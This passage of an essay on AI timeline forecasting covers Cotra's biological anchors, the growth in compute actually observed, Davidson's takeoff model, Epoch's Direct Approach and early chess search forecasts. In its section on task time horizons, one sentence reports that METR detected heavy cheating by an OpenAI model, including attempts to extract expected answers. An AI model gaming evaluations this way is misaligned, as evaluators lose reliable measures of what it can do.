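Three of the six anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain, as Carlsmith had, and multiplied it by ten because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. This gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

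Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

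Larger networks need more training examples. In Cotra's model, the number of examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network with 1,700 times as many parameters would need about 400 times as many examples (1,700⁰·⁸), or roughly 10¹⁴.

### How long each example lasts

The last input is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word in a text gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon is about one second. A model that learned only from whether its companies succeeded might have a horizon of several years.

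The formula for training compute is then

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in seconds × number of examples.

With a horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, this gives

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP,

which matches Cotra's median for this horizon. It is about 100 billion times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. One argument for a long horizon is that transformative work may require learning complicated new skills over months. Evolution selected people for that ability based on their whole lifetimes, so a model might have to train on tasks of similar length.

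The case for a short horizon is that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. For example, a model that handles customer service calls has to learn to write sensible English, and it can learn most of that one word at a time. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the training compute.

She also considered a mixture, in which a fixed share of the training goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks lasting 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The compute estimate therefore depends heavily on how well short tasks prepare a model for long ones, and there was little evidence about that in 2020.

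### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. The table lists her median compute requirement for each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the probability she assigned to that anchor.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
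| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples lasting years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
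| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

These weights come from the report itself. Epoch AI's summary reverses two of them, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in its first 32 years. Cotra thought a model would need about 1,000 times as much, partly because models learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 32-year lifetimes, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

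She also reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built a transformative AI, because AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train. She therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP and was one reason she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

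The genome anchor reflects the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and genomes are much smaller. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a network with that many parameters would need far fewer examples than one with 3 × 10¹⁴.

Cotra tested this idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If the idea were right, it should have cost only about $2.25 million to train a model with a small fraction of a mouse's computing power to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build such a model and failed. But she thought the genome might still indicate how much of a larger network's training had to involve long tasks, so she gave this anchor a 10% weight.

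Adding up the weights gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough. Cotra could see how someone might put this as low as one in three, but not much lower.

### From compute to a date

Cotra then projected the three trends that determine what a developer can afford, which Epoch AI summarizes as follows. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she based on past projects such as the Manhattan Project. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

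The medium-horizon anchor illustrates how this produces a date. In Cotra's model, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If algorithmic progress halves the compute required every 2.5 years, algorithms are four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020, so the run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the anchor requires about 19 million times that amount.

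Each year, cheaper computation multiplies what a developer can afford by 1.32, higher spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.32. The combined factor is about 2.5 a year, which would close the gap in a little under 19 years. Spending reaches its limit of roughly $400 billion shortly before then and afterwards grows only as fast as the economy. This adds a few months, so the project becomes affordable in about 2044.

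The full model does this for the whole range of requirements under every anchor. It gives an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### A soft bound used as a central estimate

Cotra argued that somebody will use this method or a cheaper one once it is affordable. If so, the true probability for each year should be higher than the model's figure, and 2050 is a soft upper bound on the median date.

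She nevertheless treated 2050 as a central estimate, partly because data and testing might cause delays. She had also already allowed for methods that need less computation when choosing the anchors. Each anchor stood for a broad range of unknown methods that would need about as much computation as the example she described, so counting those methods again would have made the forecast too early.

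Some of Cotra's technical advisers remained fairly confident that her probabilities were too low. She acknowledged that she was weighing many considerations in her head that a more careful analysis would have separated. Treating the bound as a best guess was therefore a judgment that the arithmetic did not directly support.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky criticized the report in December 2021, in the fictional dialogue where he also discussed Moravec. His main objection was that brains and AI programs use resources so differently that a biological quantity is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. For example, a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought counting a brain's operations was no better as a way to forecast AI.

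He also argued that the estimate would be too high. Researchers keep learning how to build AI and rarely forget what they learn, so a plan based on the methods of 2020 should look wasteful long before 2050. If deep learning would take thirty years to produce transformative AI, people would probably find something better in the meantime. He suggested that an enormous brute-force search appeals to forecasters mainly because they can describe it without knowing how to design a mind.

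Yudkowsky's third objection was that the method might not work, because making GPT-3 much larger might soon stop improving it. This conflicts with the second objection only if one treats the report as a central estimate. The 2050 date would be too late if someone found a method that needed less compute, and too early if the known method failed and nobody found another. Yudkowsky expected people to find another method first, so he thought AI would probably arrive sooner than Cotra expected.

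Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the 2050 date in Cotra's 2020 report, because it fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. He took the match as a sign that the model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date seemed reasonable.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that computation is a better measure than power consumption because AI performance improves fairly regularly as developers use more computation. AI had also begun to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition as the computation it used came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it were similar.

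Karnofsky's main reply, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that most of Yudkowsky's criticism did not apply to a bound. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the forecasting method useful. A better approach than deep learning would only make AI arrive sooner. Of Yudkowsky's objections, only the possibility that the report's assumed way of building AI wouldn't work would undermine the bound, and Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably would work.

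This is a good defense of the bound, but Karnofsky's own forecast did not follow from it. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If 2050 was a soft upper bound on the median, his own median should have been earlier, but it was ten years later. He explained that he tended to adjust such forecasts conservatively because extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof, and this adjustment more than offset the allowance for methods that need less computation.

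Karnofsky answered the joke about thirty years by saying that people drew very different conclusions from the report. His own median was about forty years away, and he knew several people whose medians were fifteen years or less. This range shows that readers of the report did not have to accept a conventional date. It also supports Yudkowsky's point that the answer depended heavily on the inputs people chose.

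### What happened to compute

Cotra accurately forecast the compute that developers would use in 2025. She predicted that the largest training run that year would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest known run when the model was released in July 2025. If compute has continued to grow 3.6-fold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 is around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

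Cotra's forecast of growth was much too low. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Epoch figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025. The table compares those figures with the growth rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra | Epoch figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training run | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
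| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives the expected annual growth in effective compute as 3.6-fold rather than 2.5-fold. His figure is hard to reconcile with Cotra's doubling times, and Crox, in a later model based on hers, also gives the original rate as 2.5-fold. The gap between forecast and outcome is therefore probably larger than Alexander suggests. At the observed rate, effective compute grows as much in one year as Cotra expected it to grow in more than two and a half.

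Algorithms account for a little over half of this gap. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

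Cotra assumed slower progress than that. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving performance on a narrow, well-defined test, but that nobody could yet do the same for transformative AI. The argument was sensible but moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, because hard tasks have more improvements left to find. Matching AlexNet had become one of the easy tasks. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold gain each year.

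The rest of the gap comes from physical compute. Spending and chip prices changed roughly as Cotra expected, according to Alexander, but companies also began training their largest models for longer, which she had left out.

Few people did better at the time. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with those from a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. Cotra's model gave only a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070 with the superforecasters' median inputs, but about 46% by 2050 with her own. Some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023, though its participants had two more years of data than Cotra. She moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

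### The same anchors with the measured growth

Correcting the growth rates moves the forecast much earlier, even with the same anchors. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as about 10²⁹ in 2020 terms if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. The medium-horizon anchor requires about 250,000 times that adjusted figure. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 2030 instead of 2044, and the long-horizon level of 10³⁸ about four years later.

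Crox expected physical compute to keep growing at this pace only until around 2030, because the next generation of data centers would then cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. But even if growth in effective compute slowed to fivefold a year, the medium-horizon anchor would become affordable by about 2033.

The corrected figures also provide a test of the anchors with the lowest compute estimates. Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ by 2025, and transformative AI did not follow. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra had given a weight of only 5%. By the end of 2026, the largest run should use about 3 × 10³⁰ in 2020 terms, about a third of the short-horizon median.

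Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and has still not transformed the world. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learned from. Cotra's anchors concern the length of the examples. GPT-3 and its successors learned mostly by predicting one token at a time, yet the strongest models now often finish day-long software tasks.

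This suggests that training on short examples prepares a model for long tasks better than Cotra expected when she gave the medium horizon the most weight. The evidence so far favors the lower half of her range of compute estimates, but it is not conclusive, because developers now also train models by having them attempt longer tasks, and transformative work may need skills that take months to judge.

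### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extended Cotra's framework by adding a feedback loop. As AI becomes able to do more AI research, progress speeds up, and higher profits attract more investment. Davidson's central estimate was that training an AI able to do every task in the economy would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and his model predicted full automation around 2040.

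Crox updated this model in early 2025 and made two changes. One was to use Epoch's growth rates, which then implied that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. This change alone moved the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

The other change was to the compute requirement. Davidson assumed that AI that can do all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022 terms and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Extrapolating from there, Crox estimated that full automation would require about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

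Together the two changes gave a date of late 2028. Crox then tried different assumptions and allowed for slowing growth, which gave an average of about 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks AI could do in 2024 | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | About 2035 |

The change to the growth rates rests on measurements. The change to the requirement is much less certain, because Crox had little evidence for the 2.5% figure and called it hard to ground empirically. This change also replaces the biological estimate with an extrapolation from what AI can already do, so the result is no longer an upper bound based on the brain. The aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed, since AI was nowhere near automating the whole economy in early December 2026.

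Even so, two quite different calculations both give a date of about 2030. The medium-horizon anchor uses the size of the brain and the new growth rates, without any estimate of how much work AI can already do. The two calculations are only partly independent, however, because both rely on Epoch's growth rates.

### Was the method sound?

Alexander concluded that Cotra got almost everything right except the rate of algorithmic progress. Correcting that rate alone would have brought her forecast close to the dates that seemed likely in 2026. In his view, compute drove progress, the relation between compute and performance mostly held, and no new approach replaced deep learning. He also defended the anchors, pointing out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the result.

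A reply on the forum LessWrong later that month argued that this was too generous. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of about two, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the product of five such guesses is typically off by a factor of about five. The method fails if one of the guesses has no real connection to the answer. The author thought that an anchor based mostly on the nervous systems of tiny worms was a sign of this, and that it should have cast doubt on the other anchors too. On this view, the middle anchors don't become any better just because the extreme ones cancel out.

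This criticism has some force against a central estimate, which depends on the weight given to each anchor, but less against a bound. The evolution anchor can be absurdly large and still be useful, because it is meant to describe an amount of compute that would very probably be enough. Cotra's model also gave it only 10% of the weight.

The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that the approach had not changed. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses more compute to run the models, not just to train them. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only two or three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The author argued that Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of development.

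Alexander thought this too small a change to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the reply agreed, estimating that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that longer reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. The disagreement is partly about words, because almost any improvement can be counted after the fact as a better algorithm, and therefore as more effective compute. That makes effective compute useful for describing past progress but weakens the claim that progress was predictable, since nobody in 2020 could have used a trend in image recognition to predict the gains from longer reasoning.

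Other critics had identified the weak point more precisely. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, mainly the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned algorithmic progress as another shaky input. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research argued that Cotra should have used a range of possible growth rates instead of single values, and correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Using a range would have raised the probability of early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2030.

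### A bound that stands and a central estimate that failed

The report is best judged separately as a bound and as a central estimate. Its central estimate of 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI has failed, even though transformative AI has not arrived yet, because it depended on growth rates that were far too low. With the measured rates, the same model gives a date around 2030. Transformative AI could still arrive in 2050 if progress stalls, but for reasons that were not in the model.

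The report has done well so far as a soft upper bound. Developers are reaching the necessary compute sooner than Cotra expected, and the method has kept improving well past the point where Yudkowsky suspected it would stop. An arrival in 2030 would be consistent with a bound of 2050, though the bound would have been about twenty years later than it had to be.

However, the medium-horizon anchor, which the report weights most heavily, is still untested as a bound. Effective compute is about 10,000 times below its requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms, so no one knows whether that amount is enough. If growth continues at close to its recent rate, developers will pass that amount in the early 2030s. If AI still cannot do most scientific research once they do, this anchor will have failed as a bound too, and the long-horizon requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP will be the next one to test.

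## Epoch's bound from predicting human text

Cotra's anchors depend on how closely artificial networks resemble brains. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a bound that uses no biology. Their method became known as the Direct Approach.

Suppose an expert reads a long text and can't tell whether a model or another expert wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu assume the model is then at least as competent as the person it imitates, because any weakness would give it away. The compute needed to train that model is therefore enough for the task. This amount is an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a Go program can play very well in a style no human would use.

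A program's imitation of a human has to last as long as the task. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, since most games end sooner.

### Measuring the gap

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token in a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the token a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. The average loss over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss.

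Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. Suppose people end a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. A model that knows this has an average loss of 0.69, which is the irreducible loss, or entropy, of that choice. A model that expects "tea" 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.92. The extra 0.22 is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones:

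cross-entropy loss = irreducible loss + KL divergence.

An ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, can use this gap to infer who wrote a text. Each "coffee" makes a human author more likely, and each "tea" makes the model more likely. When a person wrote the text, each token moves the logarithm of the odds toward a human author by an average of the KL divergence per token.

To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.2. A judge who stops at that point will be wrong one time in ten, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76. The judge therefore needs about

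1.76 / (KL divergence per token) tokens,

or eight sentences in the example. A different inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses to argue that perfect detection of AI text is impossible, gives a similar answer. It implies that no judge of a fixed number of these sentences could be right 90% of the time with fewer than six.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge because they miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the amount of text the ideal judge needs by a slowdown factor, so an expert who notices a tenth of the evidence needs ten times as much text. They had not measured this factor, but they proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Without that data, they relied on a poll of Epoch's staff, whose median estimate of the factor was 53.

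### From a short text to a scientific paper

To connect the gap to compute, Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models. DeepMind published this one in 2022 with its language model Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N⁰·³⁴ + 411 / D⁰·²⁸,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (Epoch's web page prints 306 instead of 406, apparently by mistake.) The 1.69 is the estimated irreducible loss, and the other two terms make up the gap. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer with C operations to spend chooses the best combination of N and D, the formula becomes

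gap per token ≈ 814 × (C / 6)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁴.

DeepMind used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Chinchilla, and at that amount of compute the gap is 0.24. An ideal judge would recognize Chinchilla's text after about seven tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 390 tokens, or 290 words.

Epoch AI assumes a scientific paper has 8.4 pages of 500 words, or about 5,600 tokens. A model can fool a human judge for that long only if the gap is no more than 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 = 0.017. According to the formula, reaching that gap takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

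| Text | Tokens | Largest allowed gap | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few paragraphs (Chinchilla) | 390 | 0.24 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Short blog post | 1,000 | 0.093 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Scientific paper | 5,600 | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Book | 100,000 | 0.0009 | 3 × 10³⁹ |

The gap shrinks so slowly that small changes in the inputs greatly change the compute required. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the compute by about 90. The staff poll put the slowdown between roughly 10 and 290, with a 15% chance on each side. For a scientific paper, a slowdown of 10 gives 10³⁶ FLOP, while 290 gives 3 × 10²⁶, which is less than xAI used to train Grok 4. Fooling an ideal judge for a whole paper would take 4 × 10⁴² FLOP, more than Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution.

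### The published forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu were unsure how long the imitation had to last before AI would be transformative. Their range was about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens, again with a 15% chance on each side. The middle of that range is 21,000 tokens, the length of nearly four papers. Imitation at that length requires about 10³⁵ FLOP with a slowdown of 53.

Epoch's distribution over compute requirements was so wide that it gave some probability to amounts developers had already used. Epoch therefore reduced the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time.

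Epoch's interactive version made another adjustment in July 2023 to turn the upper bound into a central estimate. It reduced each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original value, so a requirement of 10³⁵ became about 10³². Unlike Cotra, Epoch put a number on this adjustment, though it chose the fraction by judgment.

Epoch then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra had. The model's first default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. By January 2024, after several revisions, the model gave a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

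Epoch warned that these figures were not its overall view, and Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Sempere's (2023) *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* described the compute estimate as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling law continuing. With estimates from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave less than 4% when asked directly.

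### Can the scaling law reach that far?

The estimate for a scientific paper is more than seven orders of magnitude above Chinchilla's training compute, and little theory supports extrapolating that far. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) notes that scaling laws have reliable experimental support, but that researchers barely understand where they come from or what determines their exponents.

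*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that its trends could not continue indefinitely, because the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what the amount of training data would allow. It suggested that the point where the two predictions crossed might mark the best performance such models could reach.

In 2024 Besiroglu and other Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the Chinchilla formula did not fit it well. Their corrected version lowers the estimated compute needed for a scientific paper from 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

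The correction also raised the estimated irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. That 0.13 increase is nearly eight times the largest gap allowed for a scientific paper. Researchers therefore can't tell from a model's loss whether it has reached the threshold. The estimated irreducible loss may also include patterns that Chinchilla's design could never learn but a judge could notice. The true gap would then be larger than the formula implies, and the compute estimate too low.

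Training data could be an even tighter limit than compute. Under the original formula, reaching the threshold for a paper with the least compute takes 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, while Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that there were about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens of usable public human text. Even if an infinitely large model were trained once on all of it, a human judge could tell the model's writing from a person's after about 2,600 tokens. But under the corrected formula, that much text would be just enough. The coefficients are too uncertain to show whether the plan is possible at all.

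Recent measurements show that prediction is still improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of OpenAI's models on some of the company's private code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

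Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees this as evidence that learning to predict text still brings gains, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without such a plot, the figures can't be used to test the scaling law. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

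### What finished papers leave out

A scientific paper results from months of mostly unrecorded work, including failed experiments, abandoned ideas and time in the laboratory. A model that imitates papers would have to replace this work or invent the results. A judge who only read the paper might miss invented results that repeating the experiment would expose.

The slowdown factor makes this problem worse. At the threshold for a paper, an ideal judge would recognize the model after about 105 tokens, and by the end of the paper would have odds of about 10⁴⁰ to 1 that the model wrote it. A human judge is fooled only because they miss 98% of the evidence. Missing slightly unusual word choices does no harm, but if the judge misses an invalid step in a proof, the model could pass the test and still be useless for research.

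The training loss also measures the gap on text that people wrote. When the model writes, the evidence that it isn't human depends on how often it produces things a person would not, and the loss is a poor measure of that. One strange mistake could be enough to identify the model, and it may then build on the mistake. The calculation also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, although contradictions between distant parts of a text only show up late. All these problems make the estimate too low.

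The main reason to think the estimate is too high is that imitating people requires a model to learn far more than doing research does. It has to match their style, habits and typical mistakes, most of which have nothing to do with good research. Developers can avoid much of this extra learning by training models to get good results.

### Competence without imitation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for example when a program it writes passes its tests. It can practice the steps that finished papers leave out, and its methods don't have to resemble a person's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rely heavily on this training.

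These gains do not show up in the loss that the Direct Approach uses. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5.

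Epoch AI found that the best score on a similar index rose by 14 points per year once reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 would equal about two and a half years of progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without better prediction. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. But thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the improvement between them came from something other than better prediction.

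Models also began to complete much longer tasks. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

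Later results are harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating, including attempts to extract the expected answers, than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

By the end of 2026, the largest training runs use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2022 terms. According to the original formula, a human judge could distinguish the text of a model trained with that much compute from human text after about 3,000 tokens, or half a scientific paper. Yet the strongest models already handle day-long software tasks. Models have become competent at work that a computer can check well before training runs reach the compute that the Direct Approach requires for imitating a paper.

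It is less clear how far this extends to other work. In November, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at tasks with checkable results, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

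If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, developers will reach the paper-length requirement of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2028 and the median requirement of 10³⁵ in about 2032. Reaching these levels may not test the bound directly, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone and also use reinforcement learning. In 2025, Barnett and Besiroglu left Epoch and helped found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for this kind of training.

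## Chess, Go and protein structure

No one has yet spent enough on any of these plans to test its bound on the difficulty of transformative AI. But researchers have published similar calculations for narrower goals, and some of the outcomes are now known. They estimated in advance how much computation a brute-force method would need for chess, Go and protein folding.

### Shannon's estimates for chess

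Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes how a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and then working backward to find the best move. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in each position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side has 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine checking a million variations per second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures imply about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. This bound, like the one from blind search through all programs, is too loose to be useful.

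Shannon also considered a program that looks only a few moves ahead and then scores each position, mainly by counting the pieces. Looking three moves ahead for each side would still mean scoring about a billion positions. At a million positions per second, which he called very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes. He expected this program to be slow and weak, and he preferred one that examined only promising moves.

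Programmers later made the full search much faster with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already considered. Each additional ply (one move by one side) multiplies the number of positions by about six with pruning, compared with about 38 without it. Looking six plies ahead then means examining about 47,000 positions instead of Shannon's billion.

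### Search depth and playing strength

To forecast when a computer would beat the world champion, researchers also needed to know how much a deeper search improved play, which can be measured in chess rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should average about 0.76 points per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his chess machine Belle play 20-game matches against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. These scores correspond to rating gaps of about 240 and 170 points.

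*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) summarizes the results as about 200 points per ply, or close to 100 points for each doubling of speed. The second figure is a little high, because searching one ply deeper takes six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply is 77 points per doubling. Thompson's experiments also suggested that the gains shrank beyond eight plies, about as deep as Belle could search when it reached master level in 1982.

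A forecaster could have used these numbers to estimate when a computer would match the world chess champion. Belle examined about 160,000 positions per second and was rated about 2200, while the world champion's level was about 2900. At 200 points per ply, closing the gap takes 3.5 more plies, which requires 6³·⁵, or about 530, times the speed, or 85 million positions per second. If computers double in speed every 18 months to two years, they would reach that speed between 1996 and 2000.

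This date depends on the gains continuing. If each ply beyond the eighth had added only 100 points, the machine would have needed seven more plies and 280,000 times Belle's speed. The same calculation then gives a date between 2009 and 2018.

Thompson later recalled that his own rough extrapolation put a machine searching 12 or 13 plies in contention for the world title, and he was right. Faster machines did not show the expected decline, and two of them, Hitech and Deep Thought, played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues were not sure why, but they suggested that Belle's design may not have suited faster search, or that the newer programs gained from following some lines of play more deeply than others.

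### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

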